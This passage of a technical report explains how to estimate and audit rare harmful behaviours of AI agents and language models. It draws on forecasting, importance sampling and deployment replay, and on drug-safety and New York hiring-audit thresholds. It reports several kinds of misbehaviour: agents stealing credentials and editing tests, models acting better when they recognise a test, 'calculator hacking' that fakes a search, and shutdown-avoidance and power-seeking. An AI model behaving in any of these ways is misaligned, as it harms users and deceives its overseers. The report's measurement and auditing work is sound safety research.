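Neither measure includes severity, and AUC falls about 14 times as much if the model misses test editing as if it misses credential theft. Average calibration error isn't a safeguard either, because giving the eight credential sessions a risk of zero would raise it by only about 0.00003. The total cost at the chosen cutoff and the share of harms caught at each severity level both show the problem immediately.

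| Method | What it needs | What it keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate minimums calculated from β | β and a floor | Rules that account for a large enough share of recorded harms | The usual β removes the credential rule |
| Separate minimums set by hand | A list of sensitive actions | Rare rules that involve a listed action | Nobody lists the dangerous action |
| Minimal rare combinations | Time to review a long list | Rare combinations of common actions | Most results are harmless or coincidental |
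| Apriori-Inverse | A maximum frequency for each condition | Combinations of individually rare actions | It misses rare combinations of common actions |
| Total severity | A severity score for each harmful trace | Patterns behind the most harm | One session or one wrong score can create a rule |
| Cost weighting | Severity scores and a learner that accepts weights | Leaves for severe harms | The weighted probabilities are too high, and a few cases dominate |
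| Undersampling | Many harmful traces | All harmful traces and a few harmless ones | It discards evidence that a pattern is safe and inflates probabilities |
| Oversampling and SMOTE | For SMOTE, a meaningful way to interpolate between traces | All original traces | Copies or artificial cases look like new evidence, and probabilities are too high |
| Moving the threshold | Calibrated probabilities and a cost for each kind of error | Any danger the model has already separated | It can't recover a pattern lost in pruning |

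## How often a dropped behaviour will occur in deployment

A log is usually a small sample of what a system goes on to do. Suppose the agent in the example log becomes popular and runs a million sessions a day. The 200,000 logged sessions then amount to less than five hours of use. If the agent keeps behaving as it did in the log, the three patterns will cause this much harm:

| Pattern | Harmful sessions in the log | Expected per day | Units of harm per day |
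|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Test editing | 90 | 450 | 450 |
| Reading credentials, then contacting an outside host | 6 | 30 | 300,000 |

A minimum support of 50 in 200,000 corresponds to 250 harmful sessions a day, so it can discard any pattern that causes harm less often. The credential pattern, at about 30 thefts a day, is far below that limit.

Six cases give only a rough rate. The exact 95% interval is 11 to 65 thefts a day, but even 11 would do more than fifty times as much harm as the other two patterns together. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared in the log could still occur up to 15 times a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

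It is better for the company to estimate the rate before release than to wait for more data. The credential pattern would pass a fixed minimum of 50 on the second day, but only because 50 thefts had happened by then.

### Why testing misses low rates

At 30 thefts per million sessions, testers need about 100,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To measure the rate to within about 20%, they need around 100 thefts, which takes more than 3 million sessions, and a person or an automated grader has to judge each session. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at only hundreds to thousands of queries.

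Testers often compensate by choosing difficult or hostile prompts. This uncovers more failures, but the share of failures is then a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. Models can also recognise such tests, and may behave better when they do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

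Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one safe answer to a question doesn't show that the next will be safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. They first had each model pick the likeliest next word at every step, which gives one fixed answer. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

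| Model | One fixed answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second.

Some of the increase may come from labelling errors. Another language model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of the requests at least one "harmful" answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that errors were rarer than this, at least for that model. But detecting very rare harms requires a judge with an even lower error rate.

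### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that no test has yet produced. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows a specified behaviour. Two queries can each produce 100 safe answers even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. Most of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability is likely to rise as users send more queries.

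The method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
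4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The reason for using a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. For high scores *x*, this gives:

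share of queries with a score above x ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ and β are constants that describe where the scores lie and how widely they spread. The highest score among *n* queries is roughly the one that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for *x* gives:

x ≈ μ + β × log n

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore adds the same amount to the highest score. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third of its remaining size. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

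Nothing proves that elicitation probabilities follow this pattern. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with how language models improve during training and partly by how well the forecasts work.

In their main experiment, they used 100 to 1,000 test queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

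The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. For safety, these errors are worse than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time and had an average error of about 250-fold.

Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once if each query gets one answer:

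aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A dropped behaviour can be likely to occur in deployment even when no single query is likely to produce it. For example, if each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Forecasts of this overall risk for up to 500,000 queries had an average error of about 20-fold when they started from 1,000 queries.

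Forecasts were much better for power-seeking and avoiding being switched off. Jones and colleagues gave a model various job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant doing one of these things. When no test prompt had made the model favour that option, forecasts of the option's highest probability were off by only about 1.5-fold on average. The questions were artificial, though, and a model's choice between two options may differ from what it does as an agent.

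All these results assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. The experiments also extended the line by at most about a thousandfold. Forecasting a year of the example agent's use from 1,000 test sessions would require extending the line 365,000-fold.

This method needs probabilities, but an ordinary log records only one outcome per session. To estimate them for the credential pattern, the company would have to run each test task many times and count how often the agent read credentials and then contacted an outside host.

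### Sampling where harm is common

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare behaviour occurs by sampling from a source where harm is common, then weighting the results to correct for the excess. Similarly, an engineer who keeps only one in ten harmless sessions from a log can correct for this by counting each remaining harmless session ten times.

Angell and colleagues use it to estimate how likely a model is to answer a particular request harmfully. They sample *k* answers from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, and calculate:

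risk ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all k answers

For each answer *x*, h(x) is 1 if a judge considers it harmful and 0 if not. The original model gives that answer with probability p(x), and the modified copy gives it with probability q(x). The ratio p(x)/q(x), called the likelihood ratio, is below 1 for answers that the copy gives more often than the original does. When h(x)p(x)/q(x) is averaged over answers sampled from the copy, q(x) cancels out in expectation, which leaves the total probability that the original model gives a harmful answer.

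Suppose only one answer is harmful, with probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.5 in the copy. Its likelihood ratio is 0.0002. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. If the engineer had sampled 500 answers from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

Real savings are smaller, because the ratios differ widely across the many possible harmful answers. An answer that is much likelier in the original than in the copy gets a very large weight, and a few such answers can dominate the estimate. If the copy never gives a kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate omits it. The copy therefore has to be harmful enough to save samples but otherwise close to the original.

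In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and the reduction in samples was largest for the rarest behaviours.

They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples but excluded requests for which none of those samples was harmful, so the check doesn't cover the lowest probabilities. One reported estimate is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

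Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A single low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe on a topic.

To forecast risk on other requests, they combined their estimates with extreme value theory. They used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had versions in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new requests.

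*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also treats forecasting and direct estimation as complementary, because forecasting helps anticipate when failures will emerge at scale, while direct estimation gives a more precise probability for one specified event.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use it. It is also harder to apply to agents. Angell and colleagues suggest multiplying together likelihood ratios, one for each turn of a conversation, and simulating the user's replies, but they haven't tested this. Over a long session, the product would tend to vary enormously, which could cancel out the method's gain in efficiency.

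### Replaying real conversations

Instead of designing test queries, a developer can reuse what people asked the previous model. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
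4. Have a language model count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hate, unsafe advice about self-harm, and lying about tool results.

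When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right (54%). With smaller changes included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

Forecasting the exact rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. But for the newest model, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

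The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. At a million replies a day, that is 352 cases a day instead of the 17 forecast. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

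Replay also has a detection floor, a rate below which it is likely to miss a behaviour. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a floor for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that occurred at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. This requires an expected count of about 20:

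20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, any kind it missed occurred in fewer than about 29 of every million replies. At a million replies a day, such a behaviour could still occur up to about 29 times a day, which is almost the same as the rate of credential theft in the example log.

The lowest rate an audit can detect depends heavily on what counts as detection. OpenAI notes that in a related test with 100,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The registered audit needed seven times as many conversations to detect about the same rate, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook, while ten similar ones are easier to recognise as a pattern. For behaviours already on the list, a single case counts, and OpenAI puts the lower limit at about 1 in 200,000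 messages, or 0.0005%.

The assumption that the audit detects every behaviour with more than ten cases is hard to check. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. Williams and colleagues consider this limited support because it involves only one, fairly common behaviour. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

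Agents are also harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other tools. If the new model could act on live systems during the replay, it could cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A company could use the same approach to replay credential sessions without exposing real credentials.

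Outsiders can rarely access recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed older public ones instead, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is accurate enough for a rough check. OpenAI still uses the method, and *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Estimating tails from outside the model

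Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers. Their method, RareTrap, published in September 2026, reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and score how severe the model's behaviour is on each.
2. Keep the worst tenth.
3. Vary those prompts, keeping only variations that are at least as severe as the cutoff, until there are 1,000 again.
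4. Repeat until enough prompts reach the target severity.
5. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

In one test, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last round, 33.5% of prompts reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would have produced only one or two such answers.

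Across 12 models, Eshra and colleagues needed 200 to 3,700 evaluations per estimate, and the lowest probability they estimated was about 2 in 10,000. In the four cases where they compared the average of several runs with direct sampling, the results agreed. But they measured only excessive length and repetition, which waste computing power. They tested the two commercial models only for length.

The method needs a graded score, so a label of "harmful" or "harmless" is not enough. The credential pattern could be divided into stages. In the example log, 2% of sessions read credentials, 0.2% of those then contacted an outside host, and 75% of those were harmful. Multiplying the three shares gives the 0.003% in the log. But the second stage is rare, so the company would need a finer score, such as how close the agent came to sending data out.

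The estimates also depend on where the prompts come from. RareTrap builds its prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary, so they don't resemble real requests. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

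### Behaviours nobody has named

Most of these methods answer the question "how often will this happen?", so someone first has to say what "this" is:

| Method | What it needs | Rates or range tested | Can it find an unnamed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | A defined behaviour and its probability for each test query | From 100–1,000 queries to 90,000, or 500,000 for aggregate risk | No |
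| Importance sampling | A defined harm, a judge and the model's internals | About 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples | No |
| RareTrap | A severity score with many levels | Down to about 2 in 10,000 | Only if it raises the score |
| Replay | Recent conversations and an audit | 1 in 200,000 for named behaviours, about 1 in 35,000 for unnamed ones | Yes, if it is common enough and the audit recognises it |

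A judge with a broad definition of harm can catch kinds of harm that nobody listed, but it gives one rate for all of them. A rare severe harm then disappears among frequent minor ones, as in a log labelled only "harmful" and "harmless".

Apriori discards the full credential pattern without counting it, so the company has no reason to define it as a target and will never estimate its rate by extrapolation or importance sampling.

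Replay could still find the pattern, but 200,000 sessions would be too few. They would contain about six thefts, and OpenAI's audit was based on needing ten cases to notice a new behaviour. Under the same assumptions, the company would have to replay about 670,000 sessions.

Saving the pairs that Apriori rejects would take much less work. Once "reading credentials and contacting a host" is on a list of behaviours to measure, a program can count every case in the existing log or in a replay, so the company no longer depends on an auditor noticing six similar sessions among 200,000.

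## How drug safety and hiring law handle frequency thresholds

Drug safety and hiring regulators have set rules for how rare something must be before an analyst may ignore it. Drug regulators use thresholds to pick possible side effects out of large databases of reports, but they exempt some of the most serious reactions from these thresholds. In New York City, auditors of hiring software may leave small groups out of a calculation, but those groups' figures must still be published.

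### The proportional reporting ratio

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also collect reports of suspected reactions to medicines already on sale. Because these reports don't show how many people took a drug without trouble, analysts can't calculate how often it causes a reaction. They compare reports with other reports instead.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. Here is an invented example:

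| | Reports of kidney stones | Reports of other reactions | All reports | Share with kidney stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2% |
| Other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

PRR = 2% / 0.5% = 4

If the drug had nothing to do with kidney stones, about 1 of its 200 reports would mention them. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from that expectation. For each of the four cells, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds the four results. The total here is about 9. A value of 4 roughly corresponds to the usual 5% significance level.

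Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tested the PRR on the Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions in the UK. They treated a drug-reaction pair as a signal, meaning a possible hazard worth investigating, if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. These criteria produced 481 signals for 15 newly marketed drugs. About 70% were already known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further evaluation.

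The PRR is similar to lift, but it compares a pattern with the rest of the log instead of the whole log. In the example log, it is 381 for the credential pattern, 297 for file deletion and 11 for test editing. All three also easily pass the other two criteria. Only the credential rule is worth enforcing, so these criteria would be too loose for blocking. Drug regulators can accept a threshold that lets through many false alarms because experts use a signal only to decide where to look, not to take a medicine off the market.

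A PRR also depends on what else people report about a drug. Suppose newspapers cover a rash caused by the new drug, and 200 more reports arrive, all about the rash. The share of reports that mention kidney stones falls from 2% to 1%, the PRR falls to 2 and chi-squared falls to about 2. The signal disappears even though the number of kidney stone reports hasn't changed. A safety team that recorded only incidents would have the same problem, because a surge in one kind of harm would hide the others.

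### How the choice of thresholds changes the result

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, has used a different rule. An early EMA draft guideline named the PRR as the measure for EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. In a validation study, EMA researchers required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1, but set no separate minimum for the ratio itself.

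The two rules can disagree. Suppose the new drug's 200 reports also include 30 of headache and 2 of aplastic anaemia, a life-threatening failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells:

| Reaction | New drug (of 200 reports) | Other drugs (of 100,000 reports) | PRR | Chi-squared | Lower end of the 95% interval | Signal under Evans and colleagues' rule? | Signal under the EMA study's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
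| Kidney stones | 4 | 500 | 4 | 9 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Headache | 30 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.1 | No, the ratio is too low | Yes |
| Aplastic anaemia | 2 | 10 | 100 | 163 | 22 | No, too few reports | No, too few reports |

The minimum PRR of 2 removes moderate increases in common reactions. That may be sensible for headaches, but it would also remove a 50% increase in heart attacks, which could harm far more people than a rare reaction with a PRR of 100.

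The minimum of three reports removes the most serious reaction in the table, but it has a statistical justification. If the drug were unrelated to aplastic anaemia, the chance of two or more such reports among 200 would be about 1 in 5,000. A large database covers many thousands of combinations of drug and reaction, so some will reach two reports by coincidence. Requiring a third report lowers the 1 in 5,000 chance to about 1 in 770,000.

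Near a threshold, a single report can determine whether a signal is flagged. With three reports of kidney stones instead of four, the PRR would still be 3, but chi-squared would be just under 4 and the interval would include 1, so neither rule would flag the signal until another report arrived.

The harm from that delay depends on how quickly cases accumulate and how many go unreported. If doctors report one case in ten, about 30 patients will have fallen ill by the third report. The example agent, at a million sessions a day, would reach a minimum of three credential thefts in about 2.4 hours, after 30,000 units of harm. It would reach a minimum of 50 in about 40 hours, after 500,000 units.

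### Reactions that bypass the statistics

Aplastic anaemia would still get attention in Europe because it is a designated medical event. EMA's *Signal management* describes the list of these events as a safety net. The agency and EU member states use the list to identify reports that deserve special attention regardless of statistical criteria, so even a single report can prompt a review.

The list contains conditions that are inherently serious and that medicines often cause. It leaves out problems specific to one product and conditions that are common in the general population. EMA says the list isn't meant to be comprehensive.

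These criteria exempt reactions that are dangerous to miss and for which a few cases can be strong evidence against a drug. Heart attacks are serious, but so many people have them that one report about a new drug is weak evidence against it. Aplastic anaemia is rare, and medicines are a well-known cause, so one report is much stronger evidence.

The list omits serious reactions that medicines have seldom caused before, as well as common serious reactions. These still have to pass the statistical thresholds or attract a reviewer's attention in some other way.

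### New York's 2% exclusion

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of Hispanic women and 50% of white men, and white men have the highest rate, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

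The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows an auditor to omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then give the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the group, and the group's selection rate. For tools that score applicants, the share of the group that scored above the median replaces the selection rate.

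The department added this exclusion after a second round of public comments. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists comments that two companies, Holistic AI and retrain.ai, submitted about small samples. The notice does not explain the exclusion or the 2% figure.

One of the notice's examples shows why a city might want a frequency threshold. Among 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, only Native American or Alaska Native women have an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. There are only 17 of these women, and the tool selected 7. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Even if these women had the same chance of selection as white men, the most selected group, a result this low or lower would occur about 25% of the time.

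The 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave out their ratio. Doing so would remove the only ratio below 0.8 from the table, though a reader could still calculate it by dividing the women's published selection rate of 41.2% by the white men's 52.2%.

In the same example, Black men have a ratio of 0.806, slightly better than the ratio for the 17 women. But it is based on 226 applicants, and a difference in selection rates this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. Correcting for all 13 comparisons with white men would make the result inconclusive, but it is still much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the women's lower ratio.

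Very small groups can also distort other groups' ratios. In the notice's other example, with 168 applicants, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (75%) score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1 to 0.75, even though their own scores hadn't changed. A summary on the legal analysis site JD Supra advises caution about ratios from samples this small.

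### Why a percentage fits the purpose badly

The 2% exclusion doesn't apply to those four men, because they make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants. In a larger dataset, though, it can apply to a group of thousands. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that commented on the proposed rule, received 368,536 applications in one financial year. A group of 7,000 applicants would be less than 2% of that total, even though it is large enough to estimate a selection rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

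A minimum support expressed as a percentage has the same weakness. An auditor worried about small samples could use a minimum count or publish every ratio with its uncertainty.

A better remedy for small samples is to get more data, which the city's rule allows. Several employers that use the same tool may combine their records for an audit. If the records are still too few for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must explain why test data were used and how they were obtained. Combining records makes a small group's ratio more reliable, but the group's share may stay below 2%, so the auditor could still omit the ratio.

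The rule doesn't define how much data is enough. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) whether the city would give guidance or leave this to auditors. The final version added examples but no number. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that the rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rule doesn't define what counts as a good justification for excluding a group, either.

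The notice's examples contain a larger exclusion with less disclosure. In the first example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, almost 9% of everyone it assessed. The summary must report how many there were but not how many the tool selected, so readers wouldn't find out if the tool rejected most of them.

### The federal guidelines of 1978

The 2% figure very probably comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The city's notice describes its calculations as consistent with section 4 of these guidelines. Section 15 calls for employers to check at least once a year for adverse impact on each group that makes up at least 2% of the area's labour force or of the relevant workforce.

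Under the better-known four-fifths rule in Section 4, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. However, the guidelines say that a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and that a smaller one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

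The federal 2% threshold applies to a group's share of the local labour force, while the city's applies to its share of the employer's applicant data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the local labour force but only 1% of an employer's applicants, because the employer advertises where few of its members see the job. Under the federal guidelines, the employer should still check for adverse impact on this group. Under the city's rule, the auditor may leave out the group's ratio. A threshold based on the employer's own data can therefore exclude a group that is small in that data because of the employer's earlier decisions.

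The federal guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US government, concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The Justice Department objects that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and says this pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of the agencies that issued the guidelines, planned to rescind the parts that interpret the law. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

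This dispute is about whether unequal outcomes should create liability at all, so choosing a different percentage wouldn't resolve it. Rescission alone also wouldn't change New York's exclusion, because the city wrote the 2% and the impact ratio into its own rule.

### What the published audits can tell us

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count showing that employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected and analysed audits while developing compliance software. They identify demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the areas that need attention.

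The low number doesn't necessarily mean that most employers broke the law. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, warned before the rule took effect that employers would avoid it by describing their software as one factor among many. An employer that does this publishes no figures for any group, so the law's narrow scope may leave more unreported than the 2% exclusion does.

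### What mined safety rules can borrow

A safety team could create its own list of designated harms and set the miner never to discard rules about them for low support. Based on EMA's criteria, the list would include harms that are severe, that agents are known to cause, and that seldom have another explanation. Credential theft would probably qualify, but losing an ordinary file wouldn't.

Such a list only requires the team to know that stolen credentials would be serious, whereas a lower minimum support for sensitive actions depends on someone suspecting the right action beforehand. Reviewers can then read all six theft sessions and discover which combination of actions preceded the thefts.

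But reviewers must record the kind of harm, using consistent labels. Drug regulators have a standard vocabulary for reactions, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Without an equivalent, reviewers might label two of the six thefts "credential leak", two "unauthorised upload" and two "suspicious connection". No label would reach even a minimum of three, and a list containing only "credential theft" would miss all six.

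Drug regulators also have experts to assess the signals. Evans and colleagues' thresholds produced about 32 signals per drug, which is few enough for people to investigate. Applying the same thresholds to every combination of conditions in an agent log could produce far more signals than any team could read. Restricting the search to designated harms makes review feasible, and a team could then investigate a single case without blocking anything automatically.

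New York's duty to disclose exclusions is also worth copying, because it lets someone who disagrees with an exclusion calculate the missing ratio. An operator could publish the support and confidence of each pattern it discarded, with its reasons. For the credential pattern, "6 harmful sessions out of 8, excluded because support was below 50" would give a customer enough information to object.

Complete disclosure is much easier in hiring, though, because the city's examples have only 23 groups, all defined before the audit. An agent log contains far too many combinations to publish, so an operator would have to limit the list, for example to patterns that preceded a designated harm and the rare pairs that Apriori counted and rejected.

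Mined safety rules should not use hiring law's 2% cutoff. In the example log, 2% is 4,000 sessions, so the cutoff would drop file deletion (2,000 sessions) and the credential pattern (8), and keep only test editing, the pattern least worth blocking.

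## How to audit a threshold

An outside auditor can check a threshold in seven steps. Some need only documents and interviews. Others require the log, or an engineer who will run the miner while the auditor watches. The times in this table are rough estimates for the example log, assuming it takes ten minutes to read a session.

| Step | What to ask for | A bad answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every threshold | All settings of the run that produced the rules, including defaults | A list that doesn't reproduce the rules | Half a day |
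| 2. Get a reason for each | Why this number, and what would change it | "It's the industry standard" | Two meetings |
| 3. Sweep the thresholds | Which rules appear and vanish across a wide range | Results for the current setting only | A day, plus computing time |
| 4. Review discarded dangers | Harmful sessions that no rule covers, most severe first | "We don't keep rejected rules" | 17 hours for 100 sessions |
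| 5. Plant dangerous cases | How many cases it takes to produce a rule | Results for cases that the rule team wrote itself | A week of labelling, plus the time to write 200 cases |
| 6. State the lowest detectable rate | A number per million sessions, fixed before testing | "We found nothing" | An hour |
| 7. Name who is responsible | Who approved the threshold, who bears the missed harms, and what triggers a review | "The team agreed on it" | One meeting |

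### Listing the thresholds

Minimum support and confidence are easy to find, but there may be other thresholds, such as a tree's minimum leaf size, a score at which the learner stops, a cap on the number of rules, or a filter that drops short sessions. The auditor should also ask for the software version, because defaults can change between versions.

Interviews alone will miss some of developers' choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, distinguish choices that developers weigh from those they make out of habit and those they don't recognise as choices at all. An example of the last kind is moving a cutoff after training because the budget covers only a certain number of cases.

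The way a system divides up its measurements can also act as a threshold. In the study of control policies, which set a minimum of 8 cases per situation, Liu split each measurement into four ranges, giving 256 possible situations for the pole and 4,096 for the arm. Narrower ranges would have spread the same cases over more situations, so fewer situations would have reached the minimum. Liu tried no other number of ranges and acknowledges that the choice of four could have affected every later result.

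To check that the list of settings is complete, the auditor can have an engineer mine the raw log again using only those settings. If the new rules differ from the rules in use, either a setting is missing or someone has edited the rules by hand.

### Asking for reasons

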